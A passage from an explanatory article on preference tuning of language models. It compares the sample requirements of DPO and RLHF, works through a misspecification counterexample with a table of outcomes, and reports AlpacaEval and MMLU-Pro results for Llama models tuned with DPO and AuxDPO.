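- the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε) for DPO with repeated sampling.

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, these come to 100 million and 250,000. Both methods still need roughly C comparisons before they can learn much, so poor initial coverage still means collecting many comparisons. Kim and colleagues also prove that the dependence on C disappears if half of each batch comes from a designed set of responses chosen before training. Two rounds are then enough.

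Their experiments on trained networks show a smaller advantage. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, using preferences from a reward model. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 32.0 before tuning to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 after successive rounds. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3. In a summarisation task with a smaller model, offline DPO stopped improving after its first pass, while the version with new responses kept improving over five rounds.

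### Failure when every response is covered

Wide coverage doesn't guarantee success either. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Global coverage is excellent because the reference model produces each response a third of the time, so no policy can produce any of them more than three times as often. But the model being tuned has only one adjustable parameter, θ, and its probabilities for the three responses are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1.

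Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best one. The result depends on which pairs people compared most (with β = 1):

| Commonest comparison | First response (reward 2) | Second response (reward 3) | Third response (reward 1) | Average reward |
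|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| First with third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| First with second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

More data in the same proportions would not help, because DPO has already found the best fit to those comparisons. The model is *misspecified*, meaning no value of θ can represent all three rewards. RLHF would lower θ if its reward model had learned the true rewards, because it maximises the average reward rather than fitting the most common comparison. Song and colleagues had proved that global coverage is both necessary and sufficient for DPO, but this example shows that it isn't sufficient when the model can't represent the rewards.

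It is less clear how much this matters for large language models. They have billions of parameters, but far fewer than there are possible responses. The general analysis also assumes that β is large enough to keep the model near the reference, whereas Kim and colleagues give its usual range as 0.01 to 0.1.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each recorded response. They tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before tuning, 27.1 per cent with DPO and 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO 52.0 per cent. Training DPO on relevant questions therefore raised accuracy more than changing the loss did. The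 gains from AuxDPO are consistent with misspecification, but the extra parameters could have helped in other ways.
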